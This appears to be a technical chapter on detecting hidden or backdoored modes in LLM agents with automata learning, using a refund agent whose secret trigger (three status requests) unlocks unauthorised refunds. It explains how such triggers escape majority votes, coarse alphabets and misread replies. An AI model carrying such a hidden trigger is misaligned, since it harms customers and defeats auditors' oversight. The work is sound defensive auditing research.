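An auditor who thinks of both *r* and *s* as harmless questions might merge them into one symbol *q*, "customer question". The adapter then sends a refund request for some *q*'s and a status request for others. As a result, the agent appears to answer *q* at random, giving "refused" or "status" at the start of a conversation and "approved" or "status" after *v*.

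The agent is still deterministic. The apparent randomness comes entirely from the alphabet, which also makes the trigger hard to detect. If the adapter picks the two kinds of question with equal probability, *qqqq* becomes *sssr* in one run out of 16 on average, and none of the other 15 possible sequences ends in an approval. Maehren and colleagues' majority vote over seven repeats would usually discard the approval as noise.

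Coarse outputs make this mistake harder to notice. If the adapter only distinguishes "pays a refund" from "does not pay", every *q* from an unverified customer gives "does not pay" until the hidden path opens, so the alphabet looks sound for most of the audit.

The opposite mistake is to make every wording a separate symbol. With 20 wordings for each of *r*, *v* and *s*, the alphabet has 60 symbols. The learner has to work out where each symbol leads from each of the four states, which means 240 arrows instead of 12. The number of four-input sequences rises from 81 to almost 13 million. Even 20 wordings are a tiny sample of the ways to ask for a refund.

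The larger alphabet adds to the systematic part of the work, because the learner has to establish separately that each wording behaves like the others. Larger alphabets also multiply the tests needed for any guarantee. The trigger is no rarer, since a random sequence of four inputs still has a 1 in 81 chance of being three status requests and then a refund request, whatever the wordings.

But the auditor sometimes needs a narrow symbol. Suppose the refund agent counted only status requests that contain the word "parcel". The symbol *s* would then be too broad, because its wordings would no longer all have the same effect. The auditor would need one symbol for status requests with "parcel" and another for those without. The right alphabet depends on the agent, so the auditor cannot know it in advance.

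### How misread replies create false states

A simple program can check whether the payment tool ran, but judging what a reply means usually takes another LLM, which will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the learner sends *sr*, and the refund agent replies, "I've noted your refund, and we'll pay it as soon as you confirm who you are." This is a refusal, but the LLM classifier labels it "approved".

The learner has recorded that *r* gives "refused" at the start of a conversation. Now *r* appears to give "approved" after *s*, so the learner adds a state to its hypothesis in which unverified customers get refunds. This false state looks just like a hidden mode. The learner also has to try every symbol from this state, and further errors there can produce more false states.

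Even an accurate classifier makes many errors over a long run. If the learner sends 1,000 sequences of five messages each, the classifier labels 5,000 replies. At 99% accuracy, about 50 labels will be wrong.

Classifying tool calls by how dangerous they look also produces errors. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that screens each tool call with a small classifier and passes the most suspicious ones to an LLM, which also reads the conversation. The classifier alone flagged 16% of legitimate calls. Adding the LLM reduced this to 1.7%. The monitor caught every malicious call, but these all contained the same command, so the result is little evidence of how well it would catch other kinds of attack. An adapter can avoid some of these errors by recording which tool ran and with what arguments, and judging the danger later.

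An error in the other direction can hide a real mode. If the learner sends *sssr* and the classifier misclassifies the approval as a refusal, the learner gets no counterexample and keeps its two-state hypothesis.

Repeating a query helps only if the errors vary. If a classifier misreads a certain phrase every time, the resulting false state will look stable. Checking the transcripts is safer. Each state in the learned machine exists because some sequence appeared to separate it from the others, so the auditor can read the conversations behind those separations and check the labels by hand. This is manageable for a machine with a few dozen states.

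### Building the first alphabet

Maehren and colleagues built their TLS alphabet by hand from every type of message in the two core standards, unusual variants of these messages, and messages from known attacks. An auditor of an agent has no such standard, but can start from the agent's instructions and tools, which indicate what users may ask for, what each tool can return, and which actions need permission. The auditor can then add suspected triggers from the table above.

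An LLM can do some of this work. *Formal Methods Meet AI Guidance for Correct Software Development* (2026) describes a method for web applications that uses two prompts. The first has an LLM read the application's source code and list everything a user can do on the pages. After a person checks and edits the list, the second prompt has the LLM turn it into input symbols and write the code that carries them out. For an agent, this method could produce symbols for the tools and the user interface. It would not reveal a trigger that somebody trained into the agent's LLM, because that trigger is not in the source code.

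Lopez-Miguel and colleagues start from recorded runs instead. In their method, ATLAS, an LLM alone chooses the symbols, working in three stages.

1. **Finding categories.** The LLM reads batches of steps from all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results. A result category combines how useful the result was with what it concerned, such as "exploitable" and "file".
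2. **Merging labels.** Different batches produce different names for the same thing. The LLM receives all the names and merges those with similar meanings into a shorter list.
3. **Labelling the runs.** The LLM goes through each run again and gives every step one action label and one result label from the list. If its answer has the wrong format, the program asks again.

The first stage needs a powerful model, but smaller ones can do the labelling. ATLAS also stores the most frequent real commands for each action label, the kind of record an adapter for active learning needs to turn symbols back into messages. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the labels for passive learning, to model how an agent breaks into test computers.

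The three stages deliberately discard detail to bring out recurring patterns, which is a drawback when searching for hidden modes. If the trigger never occurred in the recorded runs, the first stage has nothing to base a category on. The second stage merges labels by meaning, so it may lose a trigger that depends on a single word. The list of frequent commands leaves out rare ones. Asking again in the third stage corrects badly formatted answers but not wrong labels. An auditor could still use ATLAS to draft the alphabet, then add suspicious phrases and circumstances by hand.

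### Refining the alphabet during learning

The auditor can correct the alphabet after the first attempt, because a contradiction between two runs can show which symbol is too broad. For example, one version of the refund agent counts only status requests that contain the word "parcel". The adapter runs *sssr* twice with different wordings. All three status requests in the first run mention a parcel, and the agent approves the refund. In the second run, the first request says "order" instead, and the agent refuses.

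The adapter first repeats both runs exactly, to check that the difference is not random variation in the agent's answers. It then replaces the wordings of the first run with those of the second, one message at a time, until the result changes. Here the first message makes the difference, so the adapter splits *s* into two symbols, one for each kind of wording, and the learner continues with the larger alphabet.

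This technique is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Tomte, a research tool for model learning, automates it for systems that can store data values and test whether two values are equal but can't calculate with them. Tomte starts with a very coarse alphabet and refines it only when the answers contradict each other. This method can't refine the alphabet for a wording that the adapter never sends. For example, if none of the wordings for *s* contained "parcel", no contradiction would arise.

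Some inputs contain numbers, and a separate symbol for every number would make the alphabet infinite. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) avoids this by labelling each arrow with a condition, such as a range of numbers, instead of a single symbol. Its algorithm first learns an ordinary Mealy machine from a few sample inputs and then generalises each sample to a range.

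Suppose the refund agent, in state V, paid refunds of up to €50 itself and passed larger requests to the staff. The algorithm might try €10 and €200, get two different outputs and form the hypothesis that the agent pays everything below €200. A counterexample of €120 would correct this hypothesis, and further counterexamples would narrow down the boundary. Once the samples include €50 and €51, the boundary is settled for whole euros.

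Irie and colleagues call such samples essential inputs. They prove that a finite set of essential inputs is enough and that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm terminates. The proof relies on a teacher who supplies counterexamples. An auditor has to find counterexamples by testing, and could easily miss one if the agent behaves differently only for one exact amount, such as €137.22.

Ranges suit amounts, message lengths and dates, so a learner of this kind could look for the year in which the agents in *SilentCall* change their behaviour. Ordinary text has no comparable order, so the algorithm can only use a condition such as "contains the word parcel" if the auditor has included it as an option.

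For other values, all that matters is whether they match an earlier value. A customer might prove their identity for order 17 and then ask for a refund on order 18, which belongs to someone else. With one symbol for each order number, the learner would need thousands of symbols. A register automaton is a state machine with a few memory cells, called registers. Its arrows can store a value from an input or check whether a new value equals a stored one, so it can represent the rule "refund only the order that the customer verified" without listing any order numbers. It is simpler to have the adapter store the verified order and give the learner two symbols, "refund for the same order" and "refund for another order".

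### Growing the alphabet in steps

For their TLS scans, Maehren and colleagues arranged the symbols in four alphabets, each containing the one before. The first had only the messages for a normal handshake and data exchange. The second added optional messages, messages that only a server should send, and the connection reset. The third added 28 attack messages, and the fourth a few more unexpected ones. They went through all four alphabets three times, with more variants of the opening message each time. They left heartbeats until the end because these cause trouble with OpenSSL. This made up to 13 rounds of learning per server.

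An auditor who works in steps still has a complete machine for the smaller alphabet if learning fails on a larger one. The auditor can also reuse much of the earlier work. In the successful scans, saved replies covered an average of 99.8% of the learner's requests, so the adapter rarely had to contact the servers.

An auditor of the refund agent could begin with *r*, *v* and *s*, then add new sessions that keep the old memory, then different dates and unusual tool results, and finally a list of suspicious phrases. If a new symbol adds a state or opens another path to a payment, the auditor can investigate that state or path first. But the adapter can reuse a saved reply only if the agent would give the same reply again, which is far from certain with an LLM.

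## Resets and answers that vary from run to run

An agent can answer the same input sequence differently on two runs, either because something from an earlier run may have survived the reset or because the model itself may vary. A careful auditor can fix the first problem. The second usually requires choosing a method to handle the variation, and some methods that remove unwanted variation also remove hidden modes.

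### What a reset has to undo

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, the memory, the available tools and the environment, which includes files, databases and the clock. A full reset restores all of this before every output query. The server that runs the model also caches earlier calculations, which can carry over between queries.

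| What can carry over | How to reset it | Possible effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Open a new one | An earlier proof of identity still counts |
| Stored memory | Restore a saved copy | A note says the customer is verified |
| Files and databases | Restore a snapshot | The order is already refunded, so the agent refuses |
| Tool state | Restart the test copies of the tools | The identity tool still has a customer logged in |
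| Clock | Set the same starting time | The period for returns has ended |
| Server caches | Turn them off or restart the server | A rounding difference tips a close decision |

State left over from an earlier query can create a path that looks exactly like a hidden mode. Suppose the adapter opens a new conversation for each query but doesn't clear the refund agent's memory. The learner first sends *r* and gets "refused". It then sends *v*, and the agent saves a note that the customer is verified, so every later run starts in V. When the learner sends *sr*, it gets "status" and "approved", and wrongly infers that a single status request unlocks refunds.

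Nothing contradicts this conclusion until the learner sends another sequence that starts with *r*. If it had sent *sr* before *v*, the false path would not have appeared. An auditor can therefore test the reset by running the same list of sequences in two orders and comparing the answers.

The input symbol that opens a new session and keeps the memory doesn't replace a full reset. If a query includes it, the adapter still has to restore the original memory before the next query.

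Caches are easy to overlook because they don't give the agent any new information. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses its calculations for that text, which can change how later numbers are rounded. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tool-using tasks, with open models, no deliberate randomness and one request at a time. Without this reuse, repeated runs produced identical tokens (words or parts of words).

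With reuse on, the results depended on a second cache, in which the server program llama.cpp stores whole conversations. In one configuration, two runs gave different answers on 31 of the 80 tasks when this cache was on, and on one task when it was off. A single changed token counted as a difference, so many of these differences would not change an output symbol. When the researchers restored the caches to the same state before each run, the answers repeated exactly.

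They also found that the server's command for erasing the cache reported success but erased nothing. An auditor should therefore check a reset by reading back the memory, files and databases.

### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

At each step, an LLM gives every possible next token a score. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability of token *i* with score *z*ᵢ:

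P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Lowering the temperature, *T*, raises the chance that the server picks the most likely token. At temperature zero it always picks that token, so in theory its answers are repeatable.

But *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it.

Even where the setting works, the answers of hosted models still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to the number of requests a server handles at once. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions. The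 scores of possible next tokens therefore shift slightly with traffic, and if two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". An adapter would probably map all 80 texts to one output symbol. But in an agent, a changed token can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call affects everything that follows.

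This kind of variation occurs mostly in close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but is significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that firmly refuses a request should therefore rarely change its answer because of rounding, but an undecided one may change it often.

Agents' results on individual tasks can vary substantially from run to run. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation in scores and sometimes increased it.

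Total scores can hide variation between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, in which the share of correct answers varied by only 0.84 percentage points. The individual answers, which a learner depends on, may vary much more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

The choice of output symbols can reduce how much the recorded answers vary between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs with six models and found that agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. Symbols that record only which tool ran should therefore be fairly stable, but they would miss a mode that changes only the details, such as the account that receives a refund.

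Hosted models can also change permanently. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace a model without notice under the same name. An auditor can check for this by repeating a few fixed sequences every day, and discard the saved answers if the model has changed.

An auditor with a private copy of the model can remove most of this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when a single request in a batch needed repeatable answers, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why repeatable answers are used mainly for debugging and verification. The slowdown may well be acceptable for an audit.

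However, temperature zero can hide the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Suppose one token decides whether the refund agent approves a refund, and at temperature 1 the agent picks the approving token 10% of the time and the refusing token 90% of the time. By the formula above, the chance of an approval falls to about 1.2% at temperature 0.5 and to zero at temperature zero. If customers use the agent at temperature 1, the auditor has to test it at temperature 1 too.

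### Repeating a query and taking a vote

The simplest way to handle the remaining variation is to repeat a query and keep the most common answer. The auditor should first check that no input symbol is too broad, since an overly broad symbol also makes an agent look random.

When Maehren and colleagues took the most common of seven answers in their TLS scans, they replaced the saved answer with it and restarted the learning algorithm, because the algorithm could not handle contradictions. If a server's answers kept varying, the contradictions and restarts continued until the time limit.

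Suppose each run of a query gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A majority of seven is wrong if at least four runs are wrong:

P(wrong) = Σₖ₌₄⁷ C(7, *k*) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0027

Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the seven runs. The vote is wrong about 0.27% of the time, or about 27 times in 10,000 queries, compared with 1,000 times for single runs. An error rate of 0.1 is plausible for an agent, if somewhat high. If every task in *WatchPoint* had the same chance of an untypical result, a flip rate of 11.5% would correspond to a chance of about 6% per run.

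The calculation assumes that every query is run seven times and that the runs are independent. Maehren and colleagues voted only after a contradiction, so a wrong first answer could remain until a later query repeated the same inputs. Runs in quick succession may all happen while the server is in the same condition and go wrong in the same way, so it is better to spread them out.

A majority vote is likely to miss a hidden mode that appears only rarely. Suppose the refund agent's trigger is unreliable, so that *sssr* ends in an approval in only one run in ten. By the same arithmetic as before, the vote returns "refused" 99.73% of the time, so the learner almost always misses the approval, which is now the answer that matters.

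Yet there is a 52% chance that at least one of the seven runs ends in an approval. When that happens, the transcripts contain the evidence, but the vote discards it. An auditor should therefore save every minority answer and check whether it breaks a rule. If the payment tool ran for an unverified customer after a proper reset, that one run proves that the agent can do this. With 29 runs of *sssr*, the chance of seeing at least one approval is 95%.

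### Learners that revise what they have stored

Repeating every query and taking the majority answer wastes effort when the first answer was right. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets some errors reach the learner and corrects them later.

Their method stores the answers outside the learner, in a tree of input sequences and outputs. A separate component, the Reviser, answers the learner's queries from this tree and runs a sequence on the system only when the tree has no answer. If a new answer contradicts the tree, the Reviser removes the conflicting information and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its hypothesis from the remaining answers without repeating those queries on the system.

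The Reviser needs a rule for which of two conflicting answers to keep. Keeping the most recent answer suits a system that changes during the audit, such as a hosted model that the provider updates, while keeping the most frequent one suits random errors. The auditor can also use the hypothesis that came up most often during learning as the final machine, instead of the last hypothesis.

Ferreira and colleagues tested the method on 36 state machines of real systems, with 4 to 66 states, and added random errors to individual inputs or outputs. Longer queries are more likely to contain an error. If each output is wrong with probability 0.1, a query with four inputs has a 34% chance of at least one error. The method learned the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for ordinary learners that used only repeats and voting. Much of the advantage came from needing fewer repeats.

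It is hard to say how well this would carry over to agents. The paper gives the highest error rate as 0.1 in one place and 0.1% in another. If the lower figure is right, the simulated systems were far more consistent than the agents in *WatchPoint*. The experiments also used only the most-recent rule, and the paper leaves tests of the most-frequent rule at high error rates to future work.

Neither rule preserves a mode that appears in one run in ten. Keeping the most frequent answer discards it, just as a vote does. Keeping the most recent answer retains it in the hypothesis only until the next refusal. But a log of the conflicts would show that *sssr* keeps causing them, giving the auditor a reason to examine that sequence more closely.

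### Wrong answers that stay the same

Repeating a query cannot correct a mistake that occurs every time, such as a classifier's misreading of a certain phrase. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) studied this problem in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, using an LLM as the teacher rather than as the system being learned. The LLM read a description of a rule and judged whether particular sequences satisfied it.

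In one test, GPT-4o-mini was asked 30 times for each number in a set whether that number was divisible by three. For several numbers, it was wrong more than half the time, so taking a majority vote over more runs would only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

Their algorithm, CAPAL, learns machines that answer yes or no. It doesn't rely on any single answer to decide whether two input sequences *u* and *v* lead to the same state, but compares many answers:

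1. It appends the same *m* continuations to *u* and to *v*, and calculates the share *D* of continuations for which the two answers differ.
2. It estimates the error rate η. If *u* and *v* lead to the same state, their answers differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability *p*₀ = 2η(1 − η).
3. It treats the states as the same if *D* ≤ *p*₀ + τ. The allowance for chance, τ, is √(ln(2/α) / 2*m*) up to a fixed maximum, where α sets how strict the test is.

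With an error rate of 0.1, *p*₀ is 0.18, so even two sequences that lead to the same state should disagree on 18% of continuations.

This test works best when two states differ on many continuations, but the states that lead up to a trigger usually don't. Suppose the yes-or-no question for the refund agent is whether a sequence ends in an approval. Of the 39 continuations of up to three inputs, only *ssr* separates U0 from U1. That one difference raises the expected disagreement from 18% to just under 20%. The threshold for 39 continuations and α = 0.05 is about 40%, if the maximum for τ allows it, so the test would treat U0 and U1 as the same state.

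CAPAL can still recover if it receives a counterexample. Chen and colleagues assume that the teacher always supplies one when the hypothesis is wrong, and that every counterexample is valid. They prove that CAPAL very probably learns the exact machine under these assumptions if the error rate is below one half.

In tests on 200 machines with 2 to 50 states, CAPAL worked best with a prompting method that gave the LLM an error rate of 4.7%. With that method, CAPAL learned 82% of the machines exactly, compared with 54% for Angluin's original algorithm.

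An auditor can't make the same assumption. A counterexample from a real agent may come from a misread reply, and a test suite may miss a real one. Chen and colleagues also ran CAPAL with a teacher that failed to supply a counterexample up to 10% of the time, and it still usually learned 80% to 95% of the machines. But these failures were random, so a later attempt could succeed, whereas a test suite that is too short to reach a trigger will miss it every time.

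### Learning the probabilities as well

The methods above all look for one correct answer to each query. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for learning how often each answer occurs instead. A Markov decision process is a state machine in which an input can lead to several next states, each with a fixed probability. The paper's example is a faulty coffee machine. After a coin and a button press, it makes coffee with probability 0.8 and resets itself with probability 0.2.

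The learner treats two histories of inputs and outputs as leading to the same state only if they end in the same output and every continuation has the same output probabilities after both. In the ideal version, a teacher supplies the exact probabilities. The practical version estimates them from repeated runs, and Tappler and colleagues show that its model becomes correct as data grows without limit.

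Such a learner could represent a refund agent that approves 10% of unverified refund requests after the trigger and none before it. A majority vote over repeated runs would leave those approvals out of the learned machine.

The price is the number of runs. Suppose an agent does something unwanted in 1% of runs from one state and 5% from another. For a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time, the standard approximation for the runs needed from each state is

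*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.01 · 0.99 + 0.05 · 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 280.

A learner makes many such comparisons, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce many false states. Reducing it to 0.1% and raising the detection rate to 95% takes about 880 runs from each state. These figures are for a single continuation.

The method also requires the output to reveal which of the possible next states the system has entered, but the output may not reveal a switch to a hidden mode. Suppose that each status request from the third in a row onwards has a 10% chance of silently moving the refund agent to V. The chance that the next refund request succeeds is then 10% after three status requests, 19% after four and about 27% after five. Because the probability is different for every count, an exact model that meets the requirement would need infinitely many states, so the learner could only approximate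 it.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) combines this kind of learning with a check of each hypothesis against stated rules. An auditor could use this approach to focus on rules about payments or private data, without having to estimate every probability accurately.

### Which method suits which mode

Ferreira, Chen, Tappler and their colleagues did not test their learners on LLM agents, so any advice on which learner to use is inference. To help choose, the auditor could run a short trial of a few dozen sequences, 30 times each, and read the transcripts wherever the answers differ.

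**If the mode follows its trigger almost every time**, repeated runs with a majority vote are enough, and a conflict-aware learner may need fewer repeats. Most of the planted backdoors in the previous section were this reliable. If the auditor has a private copy of the agent, repeatable calculations are even better, provided the mode also appears at the temperature used.

If a mode is rare but breaks a clear rule, the auditor should test at the temperature that customers use and search all the runs for violations, including runs whose answers were outvoted. The learner can still build its hypothesis from the majority answers. The auditor doesn't need to compare probabilities, because the forbidden action should never happen at all.

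**Some modes make an ordinary fault more common.** DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote weaker code when prompts mentioned Tibet. To detect a mode like this, the auditor has to compare how often the fault occurs. If the auditor already suspects a trigger, comparing two large sets of runs, one with it and one without, is simpler than learning a whole machine. A stochastic learner makes sense only when the auditor doesn't know which sequence of events causes the change and the alphabet is small.

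If the agent changes during the audit, a conflict-aware learner that keeps the most recent answers can follow the change. The auditor should also keep the older answers, because a mode that starts on a certain date looks the same as an update by the provider.

**The adapter may be misreading replies.** By comparing many continuations, CAPAL can find suspicious labels, but it could also dismiss *sssr* as an error because no other sequence of that length reveals the trigger. The auditor should read the transcript before discarding any answer that repeats reliably.

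## Running the learning algorithm

Once the adapter returns one settled answer for each input sequence, the learner can start. L# (pronounced "L sharp") is an algorithm that Vaandrager and colleagues built on their notion of apartness. It is easy to follow by hand because it keeps every answer in a single tree. The root is the start of a conversation, and each branch is an input with the output it produced. Each position in the tree is a point that some conversation has reached. Two positions may represent the same state of the agent.

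L# keeps a set of known states, which are positions it has shown to be different from one another. The positions one input beyond a known state form the frontier. The algorithm applies four rules, leaving the last until none of the others applies:

1. If a frontier position is apart from every known state, it becomes a known state.
2. If the learner has not yet tried some input from a known state, it tries it.
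3. If a frontier position could still be either of two known states, the learner takes a sequence that separates those two and sends it from the frontier position. The answer rules out at least one of them.
4. Otherwise, every frontier position matches exactly one known state. The learner merges each with its match and proposes the resulting machine in an equivalence query. If it gets a counterexample, it adds it to the tree.

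### From one state to two

At first, the only known state is the start of the conversation. The learner sends *r*, *v* and *s* and gets "refused", "verified" and "status". With only one known state, all three new positions match it, so the first hypothesis is a machine with a single state that refuses every refund. The real agent approves a refund after *v*, so the equivalence query returns the counterexample *vr*, the only sequence of two inputs that exposes the mistake.

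The sequence *r* now separates the position after *v* from the start, so that position becomes the second known state. The learner tries the other two inputs from there (*vv* and *vs*). It then sends *r* from each frontier position, which takes five more queries: *rr*, *sr*, *vrr*, *vvr* and *vsr*. After ten output queries and one counterexample, the tree looks like this:

```
start ─┬─ r: refused ──── r: refused
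       ├─ v: verified ─┬─ r: approved ── r: approved
       │               ├─ v: verified ── r: approved
       │               └─ s: status ──── r: approved
       └─ s: status ───── r: refused
```

A refund request fails at the start, after *r* and after *s*, but succeeds at every point after *v*. The learner therefore proposes the two-state machine that the designers intended.

None of the rules would make the learner test *s* further. It tests frontier positions only with sequences that have already separated two known states, and so far only *r* has done so. Since a refund request after one status request is refused, *s* seems to change nothing.

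### What the counterexample adds

The second equivalence query returns *sssr*, which ends in an approval. The learner adds it to the tree and detects a conflict. According to the hypothesis, the agent is still in its starting state after *ss*. But *sr* ends in a refusal when run from the start and in an approval when run after *ss*.

To find out which arrow is wrong, the learner sends *ssr* and gets a refusal. This answer separates the start from the position after *s*, because *ssr* ends in a refusal from the first and in an approval from the second. The position after *s* is also apart from V, which approves refunds at once, so it becomes a known state. The position after *ss* follows immediately: *r* separates it from V, and *sr* separates it from the other two. The lower part of the tree now looks like this:

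```
start ─┬─ (branches for r and v as before)
       └─ s: status ─┬─ r: refused
                     └─ s: status ─┬─ r: refused
                                   └─ s: status ── r: approved
```

One counterexample and one output query have revealed both missing states. The start is U0, and the positions after *s* and *ss* are U1 and U2. The learner still has to work out where the remaining arrows lead, but it needs no further queries for the three arrows out of V, because the earlier approvals after *vr*, *vv* and *vs* rule out all three U-states.

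| Frontier position | New queries | What the refund requests at the end show | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| after *r* | *rsr*, *rssr* | both refused | U0 |
| after *sr* | *srsr*, *srssr* | both refused | U0 |
| after *ssr* | *ssrsr*, *ssrssr* | both refused | U0 |
| after *sv* | *sv*, *svr* | approved | V |
| after *ssv* | *ssv*, *ssvr* | approved | V |
| after *sss* | none | approved in *sssr* | V |

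The earlier query *rr* already showed that the position after *r* can't be V. It can't be U2 either, because *sr* from U2 ends in an approval, whereas *rsr* ends in a refusal. Similarly, *ssr* from U1 ends in an approval, whereas *rssr* ends in a refusal, which excludes U1 and leaves only U0.

The third hypothesis has four states and is correct. The whole run took 21 output queries and three equivalence queries.

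The learner didn't find the trigger by itself. The counterexample contained it, and the algorithm only worked out which states it implied and where the other arrows led. With a real agent, the auditor has to find *sssr* by testing. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) notes that learned models usually stay very small without counterexamples.

A learner can test longer input sequences on its own, but the number of queries grows quickly with their length. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager) presents a version of L# that needs no equivalence queries. It tries every sequence of *h* + 1 inputs from each known state, and it learns the correct machine if every pair of states can be separated by a sequence of at most *h* inputs. The refund agent requires *h* = 3, because no sequence shorter than *ssr* separates U0 from U1. By the paper's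 formulas, this takes between 243 and 324 output queries instead of 21. If the trigger were ten status requests, it would take at least 1.3 million.

Kruger and colleagues also examined 46 models of protocol implementations and bank cards. In more than two thirds of them, one or two inputs were enough to separate any two states. Triggers that depend on a count, like the refund agent's, can require many more inputs.

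### Why the result is the smallest machine that fits

L# adds a state only when the answers require it. The known states are all apart, so no machine that fits the answers can merge any two of them. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) uses this step in a computer-checked proof. The hypothesis has one state for each known state, and the learner checks that it reproduces every answer in the tree before proposing it. So no smaller machine fits the answers. Because each frontier position matches only one known state, no other machine of the same size fits them either.

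The two-state hypothesis was also the smallest machine that fitted the answers so far. Favouring small machines leads the auditor to miss a hidden mode until a counterexample arrives, because a machine can fit ordinary answers without the states that make up that mode.

### How many queries the learner needs

The best algorithms need on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* output queries, where *k* is the number of input symbols, *n* is the number of states in the smallest correct machine, and *m* is the length of the longest counterexample. The first term arises because the machine has *kn* arrows and the learner may have to compare the end of each arrow with up to *n* states. The second arises because the teacher rejects at most *n* − 1 hypotheses, and analysing each counterexample takes about log *m* queries.

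For L#, Wissmann proved an exact upper limit that counts both kinds of query:

(*k* + 1) · *n* · (*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1) · ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ + 1

For the refund agent, with *k* = 3, *n* = 4 and *m* = 4, the limit is 91 queries, and the run above took 24. Real systems also tend to need far fewer queries than the worst case. On benchmark models with up to 66 states, Vaandrager and colleagues found that L# needed between *kn* and 4*kn* output queries. These counts leave out the tests needed to find the counterexamples.

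Kruger and colleagues constructed a family of machines for which every learner needs on the order of *kn*² queries, so no algorithm can do much better than that in the worst case. By their formula, L# could need more than 10,000 output queries for a machine with 66 states and 13 inputs, whereas 4*kn* is about 3,400.

It is less clear whether the number of queries has to depend on the length of the counterexamples. Kruger and colleagues proved that it does for L#. *How to Handle Long Counterexamples* (Kruger, 2023) says the question has been open for 25 years for learning algorithms in general.

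All these figures assume a teacher who supplies counterexamples. In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) recalls an argument based on passwords that output queries alone are not enough for efficient learning, and proves that equivalence queries alone are not enough either. Wissmann checked by computer that, even with both kinds of query, no algorithm is efficient if the teacher rejects wrong hypotheses without giving a counterexample.

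The proof considers a machine that behaves differently only after one particular sequence of inputs, which is in effect a hidden mode. The teacher can answer so that each query rules out at most one candidate for this sequence. With three symbols and a secret sequence of ten inputs, there are 59,049 candidates, and the learner may have to go through almost all of them. If the teacher supplies counterexamples of no more than 16 inputs, Wissmann's limit for a machine of this size is below 700 queries.

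### Storage and long counterexamples

Counterexamples can be much longer than *sssr*, especially if they come from records of real conversations. The main algorithms differ in how they store answers and how they handle the irrelevant parts of a long counterexample.

| Algorithm | What it stores | What it does with a long counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| L* (Angluin's original) | A table with a row for each sequence that leads to a position and a column for each ending tried from there | Adds every beginning of the counterexample as a row |
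| L* with Rivest and Schapire's improvement | The same table | Finds one useful ending by binary search and adds it as a column |
| TTT | Three small trees: one for reaching states, one for telling them apart and one for the endings used | Finds an ending in the same way, then replaces it with shorter ones |
| L# | A tree of all answers | Uses binary search to trace the conflict back to the frontier, and may keep a long separating sequence |

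After the first ten queries on the refund agent, an L* table could have seven rows (start, *r*, *s*, *v*, *vr*, *vv* and *vs*) and a single column, *r*. The rows for start, *r* and *s* would contain "refused", and the other four would contain "approved".

Suppose the counterexample to the two-state hypothesis came from a customer who asked for the status 20 times and then received a refund. The original L* would add 21 rows to its table. L# would instead test a refund request after 10, 5, 2 and then 3 status requests, and the agent would reply "approved", "approved", "refused" and "approved". These four queries reduce the long conversation to the same trigger as before.

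The binary search cannot always remove the padding. Isberner and colleagues describe a file that a program can write to only if an earlier command changed the file's access mode. The command has no visible effect until the program opens the file and writes to it. A recorded run may contain many rounds of opening, reading and closing before and after the command. An algorithm that stores part of this padding sends it again in later queries.

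TTT avoids this problem by building short endings from ones it already has. Isberner and colleagues tested it with random counterexamples of up to 3,000 inputs. On a model of a telephone system with 664 states, Rivest and Schapire's version needed up to 1,100 times as many inputs as TTT. Algorithms that add nearly every beginning or ending of a counterexample, including the original L*, ran out of memory.

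Kruger shows that L# can also leave unnecessary inputs in a counterexample. Her example is a four-state coffee machine that counts three coins, much as the refund agent counts status requests. L# shortens a counterexample from 17 inputs to seven, but three of those seven are unnecessary presses of the coffee button. Her modified version of L# used 20.5% fewer inputs during learning in tests where long separating sequences were common.

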